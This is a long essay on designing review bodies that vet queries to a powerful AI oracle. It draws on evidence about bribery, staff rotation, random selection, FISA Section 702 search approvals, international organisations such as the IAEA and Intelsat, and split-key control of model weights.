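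Prat's theoretical paper *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) shows that publishing the results of an expert's decisions encourages good work, but publishing only the decisions can encourage the expert to do whatever a competent person would be expected to do. A review body should therefore be more willing to publish how its forecasts turned out than who argued for what.

### What to open, and when

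Individual votes need the most care. In Dal Bó's model, an outsider can buy a committee cheaply if the votes are visible. Delaying publication does not remove the danger, because the outsider can promise to pay when the log opens. Commitments add a subtler risk, because a member who knows the random number used to encode their vote can use it to prove to a briber how they voted, so only the auditors should hold those numbers.

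The rest of the log can be more open, in roughly this order:

| Part of the log | Who should see it, and when |
|---|---|
| Daily codes, rules, members' financial interests, agendas and who set them | Everyone, at once |
| Ordinary queries, with the submitter and the decision | Everyone, at once |
| Ordinary answers | Everyone at the same moment, after a short check for hazards |
| Answers that would disrupt what they predict, such as the drug forecast | Everyone, once the event is over |
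| Names of people who read an answer early, with times | Auditors at once, everyone when the answer is public |
| Transcripts of discussions | Auditors at once, everyone after about five years, without the hazardous passages |
| Individual votes | Auditors only |
| Hazardous queries and answers | Auditors with the right expertise, who must renew the secrecy each year |

The last row is the easiest to abuse because anything the body puts there may never be published. The body can often publish the submitter's name and the date even when it can't publish the question, and a company that repeatedly appears beside sealed entries deserves a closer look. The body should also publish yearly totals of what it sealed, opened and kept sealed after review, which the American software-flaw reports do not include. If sealed queries rose from 1 percent of the total to 30 percent, the auditors would have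 to explain whether the oracle's work had become much more dangerous or someone was using secrecy to hide things.

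## Rotation, random selection and members with opposed interests

A log helps auditors find a corrupt vote after a member casts it. Three older safeguards make such a vote less likely: replacing members regularly, choosing them by lot, and appointing members with opposed interests. Rotation and random selection make members harder to bribe, so they mainly protect against capture and do little to prevent honest mistakes. Members with opposed interests can help prevent both capture and mistakes, provided they really disagree.

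The evidence comes from laboratory games, company audits, Spanish universities, American courts and the FBI, whose staff need approval before they search foreign intelligence data for an American's messages. These approvals are the closest existing equivalent to vetting an oracle's queries.

### Rotation

Courts won't enforce a bribe, so a developer who does a member a favour has to trust the member to vote as the developer wants later, and the member has to trust the developer to keep the favours coming. People who deal with each other for years can build that trust, and either can punish a broken promise by ending the arrangement. Rotation cuts these relationships short, which removes most of the trust and most of the ability to punish.

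*Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999, journal version 2004) tested the idea on students in Bonn. One player acted as a firm and another as an official. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official up to 9 tokens, which tripled in value if the official accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each player 36, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other players 3. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance of discovery, which wiped out both players' earnings.

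If the firm paid a bribe of 6 tokens, plus a fee of 2 for making the offer, and the official decided corruptly, each ended the round with 48 tokens. But an official who took the bribe and decided honestly ended with 54. A firm therefore had little reason to bribe an official it would not meet again.

When the same firm and official were paired for all 30 rounds, firms offered 2.93 tokens on average and officials made the corrupt decision 43.3 percent of the time. When the pairs changed at random every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 tokens and corrupt decisions fell to 14.3 percent. Rotation therefore reduced corrupt decisions by about two-thirds, but some officials still repaid strangers who had bribed them.

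Later experiments had mostly similar results. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour for a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) found that participants playing officials in both countries were more likely to keep a bribe and give nothing in return when the bribe came from a stranger.

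These players had small sums at stake and changed partners every few minutes, whereas a reviewer might serve for three years, long enough to build trust. The experiments also leave out the drawbacks of rotation, as Abbink acknowledges.

Research on company auditors provides some evidence of those drawbacks. Italy has long required listed companies to change their audit firm every nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Mara Cameran and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors worked about 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year. They charged 16 percent less at first, but later fee increases more than made up for the discount. Companies' reported earnings were also less reliable in the first three years after a change than in later years, presumably because the new auditors were still learning about the company.

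A milder form of rotation replaces only the partner in charge and keeps the firm. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) that auditors in China demanded more corrections to the accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. A partner who knows that a successor will soon read the files has good reason to put them in order. A review body could get the same benefit by periodically handing each reviewer's open cases to a different reviewer.

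New members also rely on permanent staff. A reviewer in her second month will ask the secretariat which queries have caused trouble before, and the secretariat may draft the queries she votes on. Rotating members but not staff could therefore shift power to the staff, whom an outsider has years to befriend.

Rotation also increases the number of people who learn secrets. Over 18 years, a nine-seat body needs 18 members if terms last nine years and 54 if they last three. If each member has an independent 2 percent chance of ever revealing a hazardous answer, the chance of at least one leak is about 30 percent with the longer terms and 66 percent with the shorter ones.

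### Random selection

Suppose a developer wants a query approved by a nine-member panel that needs five votes. If the developer knows the members in advance, it needs to bribe five of them. If the body instead draws the nine by lot from a pool of 60 after it has received the query, a developer that has bribed five people in the pool gets all five onto the panel about once in 43,000 draws. If it has bribed 12, it gets a majority about 1 percent of the time. It has to bribe 30 for an even chance of a majority, and any of them might report it.

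This protection ends once the developer learns who is on the panel. The developer can then approach those nine members directly, and the promise Dal Bó describes, to pay only for decisive votes, would work on them as well as on anyone else. The panel should therefore vote soon after the draw, and the body should keep the names secret until the vote. Outsiders must also be able to check the draw. The body could publish a numbered list of the pool and then pick the members using a number that nobody controls, such as the next national lottery result.

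Random selection does not remove ties that members already have. For example, between 2002 and 2006, Spain used a lottery to choose members of academic promotion committees from the eligible professors in each discipline. Roughly 1,000 committees considered about 30,000 applications, and they seldom enforced rules on conflicts of interest. Because the lottery determined which candidates faced a former supervisor, researchers could measure how much the connection helped.

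*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) compared candidates with and without an acquaintance on the committee. Having a co-author or doctoral adviser there helped as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in research output, which is roughly the difference between an average candidate and one with more output than five-sixths of the field. A weaker tie, such as an evaluator who had once sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped about a quarter as much.

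In an earlier draft, Zinovyeva and Bagues report that candidates promoted with help from a close tie had weaker research records before and after promotion, while those helped by a weak tie later did better than other promoted candidates. Close colleagues seem to have favoured their friends, whereas distant acquaintances seem to have known something useful about the candidate. A review body should therefore exclude a submitter's recent colleagues from the draw but could keep people who know the work only slightly.

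In a field as small as advanced AI, it would be hard to randomly select a panel with no former employees of the developer. If 24 of the 60 people in the pool had worked for the developer, fewer than 1 draw in 100 would produce such a panel. Whoever decides who is eligible for the pool has much of the power that an appointing official would otherwise have.

### Members who want different things

American appeals courts assign judges to three-member panels more or less at random, so comparing mixed panels with single-party ones is close to an experiment. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller looked at cases in which judges were supposed to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They focused on cases where the majority's party would probably have disliked the result of doing so. Panels whose three judges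 all came from that party followed the doctrine 33 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when one judge came from the other party.

The lone judge could not outvote the majority. Cross and Tiller attribute the judge's influence to the ability to expose the majority in a written dissent, which a higher court might read. A member of a secret review body has no such audience. If the body also hides individual votes to make bribery harder, it should at least let dissenters send written objections to the auditors.

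Mixed panels make less difference when members feel strongly about the issue. Cass Sunstein and colleagues (2006) found in *Are Judges Political?* that in many kinds of case, judges moved towards the views of the others on their panel, but not in cases about abortion or the death penalty. Members of a review body might be equally hard to sway on a query about weapons.

At many American agencies, no party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats. A president could get around this rule by choosing members of the other party who privately agree with the administration. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel (2018) tested whether this happens in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, using political donations to estimate the views of several hundred appointees. They found that members from the opposing party did hold different views, especially in recent decades, as the parties have moved apart.

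A party-balance rule restricts whom the president may appoint but does not stop the president from removing members. On the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines government surveillance, one party may hold at most three of the five seats. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democrats, leaving one Republican. The board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) is therefore a staff report that no quorum of members voted on.

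Party is also an imperfect guide to the interests that matter when controlling access to an oracle. A Democrat and a Republican might check each other on a query about an election but both want the developer's donations. They could also trade votes, each approving a query the other wants. Balance between parties can also produce deadlock, which on a review body would block the query. The Federal Election Commission, where each party may hold up to three of the six seats and most actions need four votes, has often deadlocked.

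### Appointed critics and real dissenters

A body whose members all agree could ask one of them to argue the other side, as Janis advised in his work on groupthink. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was told to play the part. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In related work, people who heard a role-player thought of more arguments for the view they already held. Apparently, they could treat the criticism as a formality and still feel they had considered it.

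Sincere disagreement may also help groups pool what they know. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem that members could solve only by combining their information. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong choice hardly ever solved it. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when no member had started with the right answer. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985, so the effect probably depends on the task.

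A review body should therefore prefer members who are already worried about an oracle to members who take turns pretending to be. Worried members are harder to find and may tire of losing. A third option is a professional opponent, such as a lawyer whose job is to argue against approval. The United States has tried a version of this in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret.

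### The surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide whether the government may spy on particular people inside the United States. Its 11 judges rotate in from ordinary federal courts for a single term of up to seven years. But the chief justice chooses all of them, and for decades they heard only the government's side, in secret.

From 1979 to 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court turned down 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Judge Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in 2013 that over three months the court had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications. Both figures are hard to interpret, because a high approval rate could mean that the judges were careless or that the applicants prepared their applications carefully.

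In 2015 Congress added outside advocates to the proceedings of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law. When the court examined the FBI's search rules in 2018, advocates proposed that agents write down their reasons for a search about an American before reading the results. The court agreed, and the FBI changed its systems the following year. This is good evidence that an appointed opponent can improve the rules.

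The advocates did much less to check facts. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's election campaign, and no advocate took part in any of them. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2019 that the applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency. Worthy News' *DOJ office finds errors in audit of FBI's surveillance applications* quotes the inspector general calling the errors "fundamental and serious".

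The inspector general then checked 29 applications about other people. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, an average of about 20 per application. The Justice Department later said that only two errors across the 29 were material. The department was reviewing its own applications, but the inspector general had not claimed that every error was material.

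An advocate who had only the government's application could not have noticed a fact the FBI had left out. Finding it took an auditor with access to the FBI's own files. A critic on a review body would face the same limit if the developer supplied all the evidence about what a query might reveal.

Rotation may have made matters worse, because a different judge approved each of the four Page applications and so none could compare a renewal with what the FBI had told them previously. A 2024 law now generally requires every extension of surveillance on an American to go back to the same judge, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The law also lets the court appoint more than one advocate in a case.

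### Approval before each search

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It covered about 350,000 targets in 2025. Some of them write to Americans, whose messages end up in the same databases. The FBI can search the roughly 3 percent of the collection that bears on its national security investigations.

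The rules for searching this data for information about an American are the closest thing in government to vetting an oracle's queries. An FBI agent must write down specific facts showing why the search is likely to find foreign intelligence, and a supervisor or an FBI lawyer must approve it before it runs. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches about politicians or journalists, and political appointees may not take part in approving such sensitive searches. Afterwards an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each check the record.

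These rules followed years of improper searches. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that such searches increased from about 2016, often because agents misunderstood the standard. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's practices violated the law and the Constitution. The FBI tightened its rules in 2021 and 2022, and in April 2024 Congress required prior approval for every search for an American.

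An FBI audit reported by HSToday found that 96 percent of searches followed the rules after the 2021 and 2022 reforms, about 14 points more than before. In the first year after the 2024 law, the figure for searches about Americans was 98.66 percent. The audits covered different samples, so the rise from 96 to 98.66 percent may not all be real improvement. In the six months around the law's passage, 5.29 percent of searches broke the rules, but one confused analyst made most of those errors. Without his errors, the figure was 1.61 percent.

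Prior approval helped most with batches, in which an agent runs many searches under one justification. One bad search term makes the whole batch improper, and between 2019 and 2021 batches produced tens of thousands of improper searches. Only a few have occurred since September 2023, when lawyers began to approve every batch. A review body should likewise look hardest at requests to send the oracle hundreds of related queries at once.

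The number of searches for Americans fell even more steeply, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. If 4 percent of searches broke the rules in 2022, about 4,800 were improper, compared with about 100 in 2025 at the newer rate. Better compliance would account for a threefold drop in improper searches, and the lower number of searches would account for a further sixteenfold drop.

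Some of the missing searches were probably useful. Officials told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff that long forms, constant audits and fear of punishment for small mistakes may deter agents from searching. Some agents seem to read through the data by hand instead. Nobody has measured how many threats the FBI missed as a result, and the officials had only anecdotes. A body that reviews queries to the oracle could discourage good ones in the same way without rejecting any, so a low refusal rate could be falsely reassuring.

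The compliance figures also cover only searches that the FBI identified as searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court ruled that analysts were conducting searches when they used filters to narrow existing results to one American's messages, and it ordered changes, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The filters had required no approval, written reason or record. Eight days later the government reported 98.9 percent compliance in a fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), and said that reviewers checked every search for an American. The law required the government to publish the ruling by 13 September, but it had not done so by late October, so outsiders cannot tell how many searches the figures omit. For an oracle, the equivalent would be a follow-up question that the operators treated as part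 of an approved query.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. Collection continues under the court's yearly approval, which runs until 17 March 2027, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes the renewal as unsettled in November. Much of the argument is about who should approve a search. Both the agent and the approver work for the FBI, and privacy groups want a judge to decide instead. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer quoted in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), thought it a mistake to demand a warrant for information the government already holds. A bill that passed the House in April offered a middle course, in which FBI lawyers would approve every search and the national intelligence director's office would review them monthly. The Senate voted 52–47 in June against taking it up, according to Banner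 and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

### Where the safeguards conflict

Choosing members by lot can undo a careful balance among the officials who nominate them. Suppose three officials each nominate 20 people to a pool of 60, and one official controls all 20 of his. A simple draw of nine gives his nominees a majority about one time in eight. If the body instead draws three members from each official's list, his nominees never hold more than three seats. This keeps the benefit of dividing appointments among several officials, and the developer still can't know in advance which members to bribe.

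Random selection and rotation also give applicants a reason to resubmit refused queries. If a query has a 20 percent chance of passing any one panel, a developer that submits it to five different panels has a 67 percent chance that at least one will approve it. The same panel should therefore hear every new version of a query it has refused, much as the same judge now hears each extension of surveillance. But the developer then knows which nine people to try to influence. The safest compromise may be to have the old panel explain its refusal to a new one and require both to approve the query.

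Including members with opposed interests makes secrets harder to keep. A member who thinks the body is serving a rival party has a strong reason to tell the press, and the leak could expose a corrupt approval or reveal a way to make a virus spread. The body can reduce the risk by letting opposed members judge queries while a smaller, more stable group reads hazardous answers. That group would rotate rarely, since each replacement adds a person who knows the hazardous information, but this would make it the easiest part of the body for an outsider to cultivate over time.

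## International membership

A panel can include members from different parties and professions and still depend on one government, whose president may be able to dismiss every member. If several states appointed the members, no single government could replace them all. But the states would bring their rivalries to the panel, and a struggle over the oracle might continue there.

States have never shared control of an oracle, so the evidence comes from untried proposals and from organisations that inspect reactors, run satellites, lend money and judge disputes.

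### The case for seats for several states

Sam Altman told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explains how a coalition might prevent this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Each country in a coalition fears that another will disempower it, so each demands checks that a single government might never impose on itself. For example, a Japanese member of the panel reviewing an oracle's queries would object to one about how to weaken Japan's currency, while an all-American panel might approve it.

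Shared control would also be more legitimate, since an oracle's answers would affect people everywhere. The gain in legitimacy depends on which countries are included. Forethought proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Together they have about 9 percent of the world's population. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of humanity but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to have more than one country in charge.

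A state that can question a shared oracle also has less reason to build its own, a point made in a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. This holds only if the state trusts that its access will last. Iran bought an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France, in the 1970s and never received any of its enriched uranium. The European Union similarly lost access to Mythos in June 2026, within days of Anthropic's offer. A prudent government might therefore join the shared project but keep a national one going, and a rival left outside would have as much reason to race as before.

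### Four ways to divide control

Politicians most often mention the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, as a model. Martin Bridson preferred CERN. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for a less famous model, Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network.

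| | IAEA board | CERN council | Intelsat from 1964 | Forethought's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | 35 states, one vote each | Every member state, one vote each | Members, by use; the US began with 60.1% | Countries, by investment; the US gets 52% |
| Who pays | All members of the agency | Members, by national income | Members, through investment and charges | Members and outside investors |
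| Who sees sensitive material | Inspectors and some staff; the board gets reports | Everyone, since CERN publishes its results | All members | Founders each hold an encrypted part of the model |
| Who can block | No single state | No single state, on most matters | The US, or its allies acting together on important decisions | The US, or any four founders, on major decisions |

The IAEA inspects reactors but does not run any for its members. An equivalent for an oracle would audit the owner's query log and leave the owner to decide what to ask. That would be useful, but much less than shared control. No member of the IAEA's board has a veto, but members can still be pressured over their votes. In January 2006 the American ambassador to India warned that a nuclear deal between the two countries would fail in Congress unless India voted against Iran at the board. India voted against Iran the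 next month and said it had decided independently.

CERN is a useful model because it separates budget decisions from the choice of experiments. Governments on its council set the budget, while committees of scientists judge proposed experiments on their merits and a research board approves them. An oracle's member states could likewise set general rules and let experts judge individual queries. But a government would gain far more by influencing an oracle's queries than it does by influencing CERN's experiments, because CERN's convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results.

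Intelsat shows that a dominant state will sometimes accept limits on its power. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the Americans needed only another 8.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A review body could also lower its voting threshold after a deadlock over an ordinary query, but a deadlocked query about a pathogen should probably not be asked.

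The United States expected its technical lead over its allies to shrink, and it accepted less influence later in exchange for control at the start. From 1973 the agreements capped its vote at 40 percent. The same bargain would be riskier for the partners in an oracle, because the dominant member could use the oracle's answers in the early years to extend its lead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its dominance to grow.

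Forethought's 2026 proposal borrows heavily from Intelsat. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Everything else needs a simple majority, which the United States has by itself with 52 percent of the votes. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is how often a member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join in random order. Under simple majority rule, the United States does so every time, so it has all the voting power on those decisions.

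The proposal's list of major decisions does not include individual questions to the AI. If the same rules governed an oracle, the United States could approve any query over everyone else's objections. The note is presented as a work in progress, likely to be wrong on specifics, and adding queries to the list would fix this problem. But that change would also remove much of what makes the plan attractive to the United States.

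### What a Security Council seat is worth

Where votes count equally, richer states may try to buy them. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among states that serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses this rotation to test whether a vote attracts money. It compares the American aid each developing country received while it held a seat with the aid it received in other years, from 1946 to 2001.

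Aid rose by an average of 59 percent during a term on the council, or about $16 million a year for a country with average aid of about $26 million. This estimate is only marginally significant, but the pattern behind it is harder to dismiss. Aid rose by nearly 170 percent in the years when the *New York Times* wrote most about the council, and did not rise in the years when it wrote least. Aid began to climb in the year of a country's election and fell back almost as soon as its term ended.

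The extra aid rose with news coverage and disappeared when the country lost its vote. Two innocent explanations don't fit this pattern, though either would account for some extra aid: a seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country might win a seat because its influence was already growing. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8 percent, which could be chance, but by about half in the busiest years. The extra money seemed to come mainly from UNICEF, the children's fund, over which the United States has long had great influence.

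*Buying Votes and International Organizations* examines how countries voted on the council from 1960 to 2015, which Kuziemko and Werker did not. It finds that the United States rewards support with its own aid or, where the recipient would be unpopular with Americans, through loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Giving aid may also help a state win a seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to be elected.

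It is surprising that anyone pays for rotating members' votes, since each has less than 0.2 percent of the council's power by the Shapley–Shubik index, compared with 19.6 percent for each of the five permanent members. Perhaps buyers want a large majority for the sake of appearances. On an oracle's review body, one vote might settle a query worth billions, so $16 million would seem a small price for it.

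A single national owner would be no better, because it would not need to buy anyone's vote. The risk of vote buying does count against short terms for states that depend on aid. Secret ballots would help because a buyer could not check how a state voted, just as they make it harder to bribe individual members.

### Judges and their home states

A body could instead appoint independent experts from different countries. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has 15 judges, and its statute requires them to be impartial. A state with no judge of its nationality on the court may add a judge for its case.

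Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, tested the judges' impartiality using the court's decisions since 1946. Judges voted for their own states about 90 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if neither side usually had the better case. They also favoured states about as rich as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, again found strong evidence of home-state bias in cases from 2005 to 2016.

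In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) looked beyond cases that involved a judge's own country. In votes up to January 2023, judges split along much the same lines as their governments do in the UN General Assembly. The study uses only votes on which the judges disagreed, so it leaves out cases where law or evidence led them all to agree. A judge may also share a government's outlook without taking instructions from it.

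Some judges on the International Court of Justice do vote against their own country. In 1953 the French judge joined a unanimous ruling that gave Britain a group of Channel islets that France claimed. In January 2024 Aharon Barak, whom Israel had appointed for South Africa's case over Gaza, voted for two of the court's six orders to Israel.

The court can tolerate a good deal of this bias because a typical case has two parties, whose judges' votes roughly cancel out while a dozen or so other judges decide. A review body would have the same protection if, for example, Germany and Japan had opposing interests in a query. It would have much less if the conflict were between rich and poor members, or between members and everyone else, because most or all of the panel would then have a stake.

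### How China's ranking returned to 78th

Staff can favour a powerful member without any vote. The World Bank used to rank countries each year by how easy they made it to do business. In October 2017 its staff finished a report that put China 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking for months, and the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital.

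The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes how aides to the Bank's president asked what would happen if China's figures included Hong Kong's. The change would have raised China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons. A few managers, working with one of her advisers, then looked for figures open to reasonable dispute. They changed three, which returned China to 78th.

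Georgieva had become head of the IMF by the time the findings came out. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept her on, saying that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). WilmerHale did not accuse any Chinese official of misconduct.

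The Bank's managers knew what an important member wanted and found a defensible way to provide it, so China did not need a veto or a bribe. This should worry the designers of a review body, because staff who summarise an oracle's forecast of a member's economy could do the same with a few choices of wording.

To its credit, the Bank eventually investigated itself, published the result and abolished the ranking. But employees had been afraid to object, and the findings on China came out almost four years after the changes. If the Bank had made a cryptographic commitment to the draft before senior managers saw it, an auditor could have found the three altered figures in an afternoon.

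### Leaks, seizure and vetoes

If the body has nine member states, nine governments will want to read the answers. Telling the press about a hazardous answer breaks the rules, but an official's own government may expect them to share it with its intelligence service. If the answer were a way to break common encryption, nine agencies might use it while banks were still replacing their systems. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach news agencies on the day member states receive them.

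Contractors can leak secrets too. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch supplier to Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company owned by British, Dutch and West German interests. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which was not part of the project, and Pakistan used them to make material for nuclear weapons.

A country that hosts the oracle could also seize it. In 1956 Egypt seized the Suez Canal from an international company whose main shareholders were British and French, and it kept the canal even after Britain, France and Israel invaded. Forethought proposes putting half of its project's computers in the United States and the rest in other founding states, with kill switches available to the leaders of all the founders. A switch could stop a host from running the seized computers, unless the host had already copied the model or disabled the switch. But if each founder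 could use a switch alone, any of the nine could threaten to turn the oracle off during an epidemic.

National vetoes, like reviewers' vetoes, would block some useful queries, and more as membership grew. Suppose each state independently objects to 5 percent of useful queries. If nine states must all agree, 37 percent of useful queries fail. With 25 states, 72 percent fail. If approval from any six of the nine is enough, only about 0.06 percent fail, although states voting as a bloc would raise that figure.

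### Split keys

A written six-of-nine rule works only if the host obeys it. Split keys are meant to enforce the rule mathematically. Forethought suggests encrypting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and distributing parts among the founders, so that decrypting the weights requires two-thirds of the founders to agree.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of splitting a key. In the simplest case, any two of three states can recover a secret number, say 7. The organisers draw a line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 3. The heights after one, two and three steps are 10, 13 and 16, and each state gets one of these points. Any two points are enough to draw the line and trace it back to 7. A state with only one point cannot work out the secret, because a line through that point could start at any height.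 To require six of nine states, the organisers use a curve that takes six points to fix. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no information about the secret.

This protects a stored model very well. A thief would have to steal shares from six governments, and the host's own share would be useless by itself. The method also tolerates some losses, but if four states lost or destroyed their shares, nobody could ever open the model again.

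Split keys protect a running model much less than a locked one. Once six states have unlocked it, the whole model is on the host's computers, and the host could copy it or keep querying it. The states could instead use their shares to sign each query, and the machine would reject any query without six approvals. But the host controls the hardware and might remove that check. To prevent this, every state would need its own inspectors and tamper-proof equipment at the site.

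A more ambitious design would never assemble the model in one place. Engineers already spread large models over many machines, so each founder could hold a few layers of the network on its own territory and pass the intermediate results to the next. Anyone who seized one site would get only part of the model. Light in a fibre takes about a fifth of a second to travel a circuit of 40,000 kilometres, and today's language models typically need one circuit for each fragment of a word. An answer of 10,000 words would take about 45 minutes in transit, which a review body could accept. If the model first reasoned through a million word fragments, the delay would exceed two days. If only one state held each part, every state would also have a veto again. Giving each part to two states would remove the veto but let a smaller group put the whole model together.

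The choice of key-holders matters as much as the cryptography. Five of Forethought's nine founding states belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance whose intelligence services have shared secrets for decades. If those five acted together, they would need only one of the other four to unlock the model. Dividing the key into nine shares gives much less protection when close allies hold them, for the same reason that a nine-member body gives less protection when one appointer chooses all its members.

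### Where proposals stood in late 2026

Political interest grew quickly during the autumn. In September a candidate to lead the United Nations called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). World leaders at the UN then called for pacing and coordination. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, Aguirre welcomed this but said the situation required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026). On 24 November, Euronews published *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

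Altman said in February that the world may need something like the IAEA. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that such an agency was unlikely, because the technology's spread is hard to control. That objection applies to software that anyone can copy, but it would be weaker for an oracle that needed a huge data centre, since inspectors can at least look for buildings.

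Other proposals would avoid the problem of sharing control by delaying or banning superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone its development, potentially for decades. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026) argues that nobody knows how to keep control of such a system, in which case it hardly matters which states have seats on the body that controls access.

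Robert Trager (2026), who studies AI governance at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that there was little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. He proposed an international standards body that governments could set up within months. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the body would certify states that write its safety standards into law and encourage them to trade AI technology only with one another. It would not send inspectors into companies. One of his models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. About 200 jurisdictions apply its standards, partly because banks avoid countries on its blacklist.

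This seems the most achievable of the proposals, and it could make stricter ones easier to adopt later. But it would not give any state a say in what another state asked its oracle. Without inspectors, a government could pass the required laws, receive its certificate and keep questioning its oracle in secret. The threat of losing trade might not deter it if the answers were worth more.
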